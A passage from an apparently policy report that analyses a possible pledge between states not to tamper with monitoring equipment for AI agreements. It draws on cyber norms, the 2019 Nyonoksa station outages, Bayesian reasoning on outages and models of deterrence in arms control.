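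A second open body reaffirmed the norms in its final report of July 2025 and created a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026. The forum holds a plenary every year and has two working groups, one on threats, norms and law and the other on helping states build their defences. It also decides by consensus. During the talks that ended in 2025, states proposed two more norms, one on access to technology and one on countermeasures, but adopted neither.

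Governments have reaffirmed the norms more readily than they have followed them. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Ruhl and colleagues cite a reported Russian attack on Ukrainian infrastructure after the 2015 agreement as a sign that governments had not put the norms into practice. NotPetya, destructive malware that several governments blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion.

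In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had hidden inside the networks of US energy, water and transport operators, apparently to disrupt them in a future crisis. China denied it. The New York Times had reported in 2019 that the United States had put similar code in Russia's power grid, and President Trump denied that report. Code that has not yet damaged anything does not clearly breach the existing norm, so Lewis suggests a new one against planting such code in peacetime.

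A government could try to apply the existing norm on critical infrastructure to AI by designating a neutral test centre or a set of meters as such infrastructure. This would avoid negotiating a new text, but the norm protects services to the public, and it is doubtful that a power meter in a data centre provides such a service. Lewis notes that the 2015 norms do not address AI and sees no room at present for a new UN agreement.

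### Whether norms bind only the restrained

James Van de Velde, who worked on the START talks in the first Bush administration, argues in The Cipher Brief's *Why Cyber Norms are Dumb and Serve Russian Interests* that cyber norms do more harm than good. In his view, Russia will sign pledges and secretly break them, while American officials make their own side comply. Washington might not even complain about a breach it detected, because doing so could reveal its detection methods. Tools for spying also look much like tools for attack, so American officials might give up useful espionage to avoid appearing to break the rules.

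Russia's conduct supports the first part of this argument, but the report about code in the Russian grid casts some doubt on American restraint. The argument also applies less well to a meter than to a power grid. An army may want access to an enemy's grid in case of war, but few governments would need to falsify an agreed meter except to cheat, so an honest government would give up little by promising not to. Van de Velde also objects that norms against damaging infrastructure only prohibit what is already illegal. A pledge on monitoring would also avoid this objection, because governments disagree about whether falsifying a reading is unlawful.

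In *Competition and Restraint in Cyberspace*, Mazarr, Frederick and colleagues (2022) argue more hopefully that a norm can influence even a government whose leaders dislike it, because it changes what other governments and the public expect. When they finished their research in 2021, no major cyber power had launched widespread destructive attacks on another, and all had endorsed restraint towards critical infrastructure. However, norms and fear of retaliation could explain this record equally well.

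A norm also gives governments a common standard to cite when they accuse another state. After the United States announced the APT10 charges in December 2018, British foreign secretary Jeremy Hunt accused China of breaking promises it had made to Britain and the G20 in 2015, according to SecurityWeek. International law largely tolerates spying, so without those promises Hunt would have had trouble naming a rule China had broken. Joint accusations can embarrass a government, but they did not stop the theft if the later American findings are right.

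Mazarr and colleagues also find that norms spread most easily when they are simple and protect innocent lives. A ban on tampering with power meters is simple, but few people outside governments would care about it. A ban on falsifying accident warnings may win support more easily, because people could die if a warning were wrong. Ruhl and colleagues add that states disclose too little about their cyber operations for anyone to measure how well they follow the norms.

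### What governments have said about rules for AI

Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. His interview is the only source for the understanding, and VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower commitment that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it.

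The new understanding covers far more decisions, but nobody outside the two governments can say which ones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An unwritten promise would work even worse for monitoring, because each side has to know exactly which equipment it has promised to leave alone.

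In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. A promise not to interfere with monitoring would fit well with the parts on disclosure and independent checks, although Burnham did not list it among the compact's subjects.

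The G20 can act quickly when its largest members agree. It endorsed a ban on commercial cyber theft less than two months after Obama and Xi announced theirs. But its members do not agree on rules for AI. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he conceded that the technology needed careful watching. China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in 2025 and, with Russia, has long sought new international rules for cyberspace.

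The United States and its allies distrust a binding cyber treaty, partly because Russia proposed it. Lewis says Russia originally wanted to restrain the United States in a military technology where Russia was far behind, and also wants to use an agreement to limit speech. Western governments do accept some binding agreements. The European Union, Britain and the United States under Biden signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024. But the convention does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security, which would almost certainly include monitoring a rival's data centres.

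### Two states or many

Two governments can agree on a text much faster than a large group can. Obama and Xi announced their pledge less than four weeks after reports appeared at the end of August 2015 that Washington was preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking. The UN norms came eleven years after the first UN expert group.

A bilateral pledge can also be more precise, since two states could list the protected devices by serial number in a confidential annex. Dozens of governments would be less willing to share such a list, and if it leaked, hackers would learn where every device was. But bilateral pledges can still be vague. Russia and China left "misuse" open to interpretation, and the United States and China never settled which commercial spying served national security.

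A pledge between two states gives only limited protection to data centres in other countries. The United States and China could promise not to tamper with a meter in Malaysia from anywhere in the world, but the promise would not bind Malaysia, whose technicians can enter the building, or any other state that might break in. A cyberattack can also harm a third country by accident. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used, which cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

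A multilateral pledge could bind the countries that host data centres, but only if they joined. A host that wanted to attract companies might prefer to stay out.

If one party to a two-state pledge breaks it, the other has to respond alone. It can complain or retaliate, but if it leaves, the pledge ends. It may also keep quiet to protect trade or other dealings with the offender. In a larger group, several governments can compare evidence and accuse the offender together, and the pledge can survive one party's departure. But if the group decides by consensus, the accused state can block a finding against itself.

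Lewis thinks an independent inspectorate for cyberattacks, similar to the IAEA, would be technically difficult and politically unacceptable. Inspectors could investigate a short list of sealed devices more easily than whole national networks, but the political objection would remain.

A medium-sized group might work better. Lewis describes the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement whose members agree not to spread missile technology. They share intelligence to check compliance, and Lewis says violations have been rare because members see the danger the same way. A similar group could bring together the states with most of the world's AI chips, but it would have to include China, which is not in the missile regime.

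The United States and China could also make a pledge first and then invite host countries to join, much as the G20 adopted their rule against commercial cyber theft. Mazarr and colleagues suggest that the United States could start even earlier by announcing which cyber operations it will not carry out. A similar announcement about AI monitoring would need no negotiation, but it would not bind China.

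### A model pledge

The pledge below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It is for two states that have an incident channel and may later agree on limits for AI.

1. Protected objects: The pledge protects the monitoring equipment, test centres and records that both sides list in a confidential annex. It also protects satellites and other outside sensors that either side uses to check an AI agreement, whatever they are observing at the time, and the incident channel with the bodies that each side lists as its sources.
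2. Forbidden acts: Neither side will disable, block or falsify a protected object or its data, or forge a message on the channel, by any means or from any place. Neither will order or knowingly help others to do so. Each will stop any private system on its territory that it learns is doing so.
3. Spying: The pledge neither permits nor forbids ordinary espionage. Stealing the keys or secret tests on which monitoring depends counts as interference. Each side may remove any intruder from its own networks.
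4. Duty to notify: A side that finds signs of interference tells the other within 24 hours, even if it does not know the cause. It does the same if it learns that its own actions, or those of a company on its territory, have stopped a protected object.
5. Consultation: The other side acknowledges a notice within 12 hours and explains what it knows within five days. Engineers from both sides then examine the equipment together. The two sides also meet twice a year, even if neither has a complaint.

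The pledge could start with an empty equipment list, because the channel would need protection before any meters existed. It would continue to protect satellites when they switched from observing a data centre to observing an airfield, which the 1972 wording did not clearly do.

Clause 2 would be hard to apply to hackers with loose ties to a government. FireEye doubted that the Chinese state directed all 72 groups to the same degree, and a government can easily deny that it "knowingly" helped one of them. The duty to stop private systems would help, because once the victim had sent its evidence, the other government could no longer claim not to know.

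A many-state version would need changes to every clause, though few to the forbidden acts.

| Clause | Change in a many-state version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protected objects | A verification body keeps the equipment list, and each party sees only the entries that concern it | A list shared among dozens of governments would probably leak |
| Forbidden acts | The same acts, with the verification body's own systems added to what they cover | Any member might try to alter the body's records |
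| Spying | A statement that the pledge does not change any party's view of the law | African Union states regard all unauthorised access as unlawful, while other governments do not |
| Duty to notify | Notice goes to the verification body and every party that relies on the device, with technical details only for those at risk | Several states may use the same readings, but details of a flaw could help attackers |
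| Consultation | A technical panel investigates, and the accused state cannot stop it from publishing its findings | Consensus would give the accused state a veto |

The United States and China might both refuse to accept a panel they could not block. The parties could instead let the panel's engineers give their findings to every state that relied on the device, each of which could publish them. No vote would be needed, and a small country could make an accusation with evidence it could not have collected alone.

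## Telling interference from failure, and the incentive to comply

On 8 August 2019 an explosion killed five nuclear specialists near Nyonoksa, a village beside a Russian missile-testing range on the White Sea. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs sensors around the world to detect secret nuclear tests. Over the five days after the explosion, five of the seven Russian radiation monitoring stations in its network stopped sending data. Russian officials blamed communication problems, while outside specialists suspected that Russia had switched the stations off. A government accused of breaking a pledge on AI monitoring could also blame communication problems, and its explanation might be true.

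### The stations that went silent after Nyonoksa

Krzyzaniak (2019) records in a timeline for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Dubna and Kirov, the two stations nearest the accident, went offline on 10 August. Bilibino, Peleduy and Zalesovo, much farther east, followed on 13 August. The United States later said a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed. Readings from the stations could have helped other governments identify the radioactive isotopes released and so learn about the missile's engine.

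The timing of the outages cast suspicion on Russia. The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, published a simulation of where the wind would have carried any particles. According to the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*, it showed that they would have reached Dubna on 10 August, Kirov on 11 August and Zalesovo on 13 August, so each of these stations went silent on the day the particles were due or the day before. The fit is weaker for Bilibino, which lay outside the simulated map. In DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who works closely with the CTBTO, said that somebody might have switched the stations off because they lay in the path of the air from the accident.

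Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues", as Webb (2019) reports in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*. Then on 20 August Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sharing the data was voluntary and that the CTBTO had no mandate to look into weapons development. A CTBTO spokesperson also told ABC News that data sharing was "not binding", partly because the test-ban treaty had not entered into force. So even a deliberate shutdown might not have broken a binding rule.

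By 20 August, Peleduy and Bilibino were transmitting again and sending their missing measurements. Zerbo publicly thanked the Russian operators for their "excellent cooperation", according to TASS. Krzyzaniak's timeline runs to October but gives no return date for Dubna, Kirov or Zalesovo. Other evidence still came from one seismic station and three stations that detect low-frequency sound, which had recorded the explosion, and from Russia's own weather agency, which on 26 August named four isotopes that pointed to a nuclear reactor.

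Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the Middlebury Institute in California, calculated that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other, according to Pollack (2019) in *Guest Post*. But the stations were not fully independent. According to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019), the Russian Defence Ministry ran them and had also conducted the missile test. A single fault in a shared network could have silenced several stations. However, that would not explain why the failures came in two groups, close to the times when the particles were due, and the ministry had a motive to silence the stations deliberately. A deliberate shutdown is more likely, but the public evidence does not prove it.

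Cooperation continued despite the suspicion. In April 2026 the CTBTO and the Defence Ministry's monitoring service held a training course for station operators in Dubna, according to the CTBTO's *Technical Training for Russian-Speaking Station Operators of Radionuclide Monitoring Stations*.

### How much one outage proves

Suppose state B hosts a power meter whose readings go to state A, and somebody interferes with the meter in 2 percent of months. Interference causes an outage 80 percent of the time. Ordinary faults cause an outage in 5 percent of the other months. These figures are invented to illustrate how A should reason.

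In 1,000 months, A would expect 20 with interference, and 16 of those would have an outage. It would expect 980 without interference, of which 49 would have an outage. Only 16 of the 65 outages come from interference, or about 25 percent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

*P*(interference, given an outage) = (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25

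Interference is rare, so three in four outages have other causes, even though an outage is sixteen times as likely in a month with interference as in a month without. A second meter, or a seal that shows whether anyone has opened the first meter, helps distinguish interference from failure. Suppose the seal trips in 70 percent of cases with interference and 1 percent of cases without.

| What A observes in one month | How often this happens under interference | How often it happens without interference | Chance of interference |
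|---|---|---|---|
| The only meter fails | 80% | 5% | 25% |
| Two independent meters both fail | 64% | 0.25% | 84% |
| One meter fails and its seal trips | 56% | 0.05% | 96% |
| One meter fails and its seal is intact | 24% | 4.95% | 9% |
| One meter fails and a second keeps working | 16% | 4.75% | 6% |

The 84 percent figure assumes that the attacker has to defeat each meter separately. If an attack always stops both meters or neither, the figure rises to 87 percent. The last two rows matter as much as the others, because most outages will be innocent and A needs a reason to stay calm.

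These results all assume that a fault in one meter does not make a fault in the other more likely, and that a broken meter does not make its seal more likely to trip. Neither assumption is safe in a real data centre. If a power cut or a bad software update stops both meters in 1 percent of the months without interference, the chance of interference when both fail drops from 84 percent to about 51 percent. A technician might also trip a seal by opening a broken meter to repair it. If this happens in a fifth of the months with faults, the 96 percent figure falls to 53 percent.

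The starting figure of 2 percent can also be wrong for a particular month. After an accident that B would like to hide, A might put the chance of interference at 20 percent, and a single outage would then raise it to 80 percent. This is why the explosion at Nyonoksa made the outages so suspicious. A clever attacker would avoid such a moment, or wait for a storm that could explain the outage. The calculation also covers only disabling. A falsified meter causes no outage, so A would have to notice that the meter's readings disagreed with other evidence.

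### What engineers can do

Duplicate sensors help most when they share as little as possible. Two meters from the same factory, on the same cable and under the same operator, can both fail for one reason. If B's company runs one meter and a verification body runs another, with its own battery and data link, the failure of both is much stronger evidence of interference. Harack and colleagues accept that every verification tool is imperfect and recommend combining tools that make up for each other's weaknesses.

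Signed records make an outage less useful to a saboteur. If the meter digitally signs each reading and keeps a copy inside its case, A can collect the missing readings later and check that nobody has changed them. Cutting the cable then only delays the data. The stations at Peleduy and Bilibino filled their gaps this way after they came back online, though late data can be trusted only as far as the equipment that stored them. A signature also cannot correct a false input. If B bypassed the meter with a second cable, the meter would sign a reading that was too low.

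Tamper evidence includes numbered seals, cases that visibly break when opened, and circuits that erase the meter's secret key if someone drills into it. These measures reveal physical tampering, but not jamming by someone in the car park. A third state that wanted A and B to quarrel could also break a seal on purpose.

A joint investigation can resolve some of the remaining doubt. Engineers from both sides would examine the failed meter before anyone repaired it, so B would have to leave it in place and keep the building's maintenance logs. Over time, the engineers would also build a record of how often such meters fail. Without that record, the 5 percent in the example would remain a guess, and each government would choose a figure that suited its own case.

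### Knowing that it happened and knowing who did it

The table gives the probabilities of interference by anyone, including B. If A believes that B carries out three in four attacks on its own meter, then the chance that B is responsible is only about 72 percent (0.96 × 0.75), even when the meter has failed and its seal has tripped.

Outsiders could not be sure that anyone had interfered at Nyonoksa, but if someone had, the obvious suspect was the ministry that ran the stations. A hacking victim is often sure of the break-in but not of who was behind it, because the trail may lead only to a rented server, or to a company's AI agent that no government sent. After the 2015 pledge between the United States and China, too, it was easier to count break-ins than to show who had ordered them and why.

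Silverstein (2023), in *Verifying Compliance*, a study of limits on anti-satellite weapons, warns that verification can establish what happened but not why, or what a state intends. A pledge can reduce the need to know intentions. If it requires state B to restore a failed meter within a week, whatever the cause, state A can complain on the eighth day without accusing B of sabotage.

### When a breach is worth the risk

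A government that could gain from disabling a meter has to weigh the gain against what it would lose if the other side found out. Let *g* be the gain from one breach, *q* the chance that the other side detects the breach and attributes it correctly, and *v* the value of cooperation each month. Let *δ* (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to next month compared with this one.

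Suppose that cooperation ends for good once a breach comes to light. The offender then loses *v* next month, which is worth *δv* today, *δ²v* the month after, and so on. These losses add up to *δv*/(1 − *δ*). The offender suffers them only with probability *q*, so it does better to comply if

*g* ≤ *qδv* / (1 − *δ*)

With *v* = 1 and *δ* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9*q*. If *q* is 0.25, the limit on *g* is 2.25, so a breach is tempting only if it is worth more than two and a quarter months of cooperation. If *q* is 0.05, the limit is 0.45, or about two weeks of cooperation.

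In the earlier example of the meter and seal, a breach causes both an outage and a tripped seal 56 percent of the time. If A can then trace the breach to B in 45 percent of those cases, *q* is about 0.25. If A can trace it in only 9 percent, *q* falls to 0.05. A better seal would not help much in the second case, because A would still rarely be able to trace the breach to B.

The condition also assumes that the victim will carry out its threat to end cooperation. Doing so hurts the victim too, so it may prefer to complain and keep cooperating. If B expects that, it expects to lose much less than *δv*/(1 − *δ*), however good the monitoring is.

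### False alarms

In the simple condition, an honest state never loses anything. In practice, A might end the agreement over a fault. Let *f* be the chance that this happens in a month when B complies, and let *q* now be the chance that a breach ends the agreement, with or without proof of who was responsible. The condition becomes

*g* ≤ *δ*(*q* − *f*)*v* / (1 − *δ*(1 − *f*))

False alarms weaken deterrence in two ways. B may be punished even if it complies, so complying does less to protect it. B also has less reason to preserve an agreement that a false alarm could soon end.

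If A ends the agreement after any outage, *q* is 0.8, *f* is 0.05 and the limit on *g* is about 4.7, but an honest B would lose the agreement after 20 months on average. If A acts only when the seal has tripped as well, it would miss more breaches, since *q* drops to 0.56, but *f* drops to 0.0005. This second rule deters slightly better, because the limit on *g* rises to about 5.0, and an honest agreement would last about 2,000 months on average before a fault ended it. But both rules let A act without proof of who was responsible, so a hostile third state could end the agreement by sabotaging the meter.

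False alarms happen. In 2020 the US State Department accused China of blocking data from test-ban stations on its territory. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) describes the CTBTO's explanation that the stations stopped transmitting in 2018, after they were certified, and resumed in August 2019, after contract talks with their operators ended. After the explosion at Nyonoksa, Norway detected radioactive iodine near the Russian border, but its station there detects iodine six to eight times a year. Norwegian scientists also reported a second explosion two hours after the first, then said it might have been mining in Finland.

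Silverstein adds that a system that reports every tiny infraction can undermine the agreement it serves. Governments could instead match their response to the evidence. An unexplained outage might lead to a joint inspection, and a tripped seal might lead to a second meter at B's expense. The agreement might end only after repeated or proven interference.

### If the race could produce a lasting lead

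The incentive condition assumes that the two governments will still need each other next month. If the first state to build superintelligence gained a lead that nobody could reverse, as supporters of deterrence by sabotage fear, it would have little reason to care about lost cooperation. If the race has a 20 percent chance of ending this way each month, the weight on the future falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the limit on *g* at *q* = 0.25 falls from 2.25 to about 0.64. The gain from a breach also rises, because a hidden month of training might win the race.

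Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this situation without repeated punishment. A leading state and a follower six months behind agree to pause AI development. If one of them secretly resumes and the other notices in time, both return to racing. If the other notices too late, nothing can undo the result. In Gan's example, pausing together is worth 2.5 to each state, a successful secret advance 3.2 and a race 1.0. Cheating stops paying once the chance *p* of being caught in time satisfies

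2.5 ≥ *p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2

which gives a *p* of about 32 percent. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating without being anywhere near certain to catch it. But at that level a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, which might not reassure a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

The time available for catching a cheat also shrinks during the pause, because computing power keeps growing and a secret project started later advances faster. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Monitors therefore have to detect cheating faster, which costs more, and after about 19 months the two states would no longer find the agreement worthwhile. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months. A follower with as much computing power as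 the leader could catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also leaves out false alarms. But the shrinking window matters for a non-interference pledge, because a six-week dispute over a broken meter uses up about an eighth of a 12-month window and a quarter of a 5.7-month one. Deadlines for repairs should therefore get shorter as the agreement gets older.

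Gan's model also shows when a threat to respond isn't credible. If racing looks dangerous enough, a state whose rival has secretly advanced would rather stay paused than join a race that might kill everyone. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. At the highest level of risk Gan considers, the threat to resume becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous.

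### Monitoring that reassures and exposes

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states usually don't accept more monitoring, even if it would make cheating unattractive. An inspector who can confirm that a base contains no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side can exploit what it learns. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements, and the states go on arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

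Their model has one state that may arm and another that watches it. The arming state can stay closed, so that its rival has only spies and satellites, or open itself to inspection. Opening up makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also improve the rival's prospects in a war. For a deal in which the arming state stays closed, Coe and Vaynman derive a condition much like the one above:

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*

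Here *λ* is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, *τ* the chance that the rival detects an attempt, and *S* the total value the deal saves the two sides over time. *W* is what the cheater can expect once it has new weapons, *V* what it can expect if the deal collapses, and *k* the cost of arming. The left side is the largest reward the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is detected. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

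In the model, successful arming becomes known at once, which is why *λ* appears on the left. But a state could keep a newly trained AI model secret. Exposure would then depend almost entirely on *τ*, and good monitoring would matter more. Coe and Vaynman, like Gan, allow monitors to miss cheating but not to raise false alarms.

Their evidence comes from three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. They trace Iraq's obstruction of UNSCOM to a belief that the United States would use inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside, though the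 superpowers accepted inspections in the few cases where they thought these would reveal little else.

That solution is harder to apply to AI, because outside observation reveals little about what a data centre's computers are doing. Harack and colleagues call the tension between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs. The same data centre may serve a chatbot company, an intelligence agency and the army. A monitor that checks the size of a training run could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Better AI increases this risk because it can infer more from the same readings. B must therefore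 consider what A could learn from today's data with the analytical tools available in five years.

Daley describes a loop in which B restricts the data because it fears spying, and A becomes less sure that B is complying. Politicians in A who dislike the agreement use this doubt to demand more access, which increases B's fear. Technical facts alone cannot settle how much access is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

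Daley wants to slow the loop with monitoring that sends out only the answer to an agreed question and lets the inspected state check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Daley calls this filterability and admits nobody knows whether it would work against a determined state. Even if it worked, a leading state that expected a decisive advantage would have no reason to join.

### Whether a pledge eases the problem

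A non-interference pledge does not solve most of Coe and Vaynman's problem. It forbids B from breaking the meter, but B worries about what the working meter reveals. A can keep the pledge and still use lawful readings to plan an attack on B's data centres. The model pledge's ban on stealing keys and secret tests protects only a few especially valuable secrets.

The pledge would help most where states can already check each other from outside. If nobody blinds A's satellites, *τ* stays high without inspectors entering B, and a closed deal becomes easier to sustain. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an interim nuclear agreement in which a state would open its silo doors when a satellite passed overhead. This avoids the exposure that comes with inspections because a missile is visible once the door is open, but opening the roof of a data centre would show only rows of servers.

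A credible pledge might reduce the number of monitors A needs inside the building. Some duplicate meters exist only because A fears sabotage, and each one is another possible source of leaks. But removing them would be risky, because A also needs duplicates to tell sabotage from a fault, and it would have to trust the pledge before it had the evidence to do so.

A badly written pledge could make the problem worse. Suppose B discovers that an agreed network tap is collecting more than it should. If B shields the cable or disconnects the tap, A can accuse it of interference. A joint investigation of a failed device also brings A's engineers into B's building, so A might be tempted to report faults just to get them inside. B would then have a reason to refuse investigations that could show it had not interfered.

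The pledge could therefore protect a monitor only while it collects nothing beyond the data both sides agreed on. B would need a way to check the data leaving the monitor, and a right to have it paused within hours if it sent anything else. The chips it monitors would have to stop too, which would cost B money and give it little reason to falsely claim a leak. If a meter failed, investigators could examine it in a separate room near the entrance, with the rest of the building closed to them, unless the fault was in the wiring.
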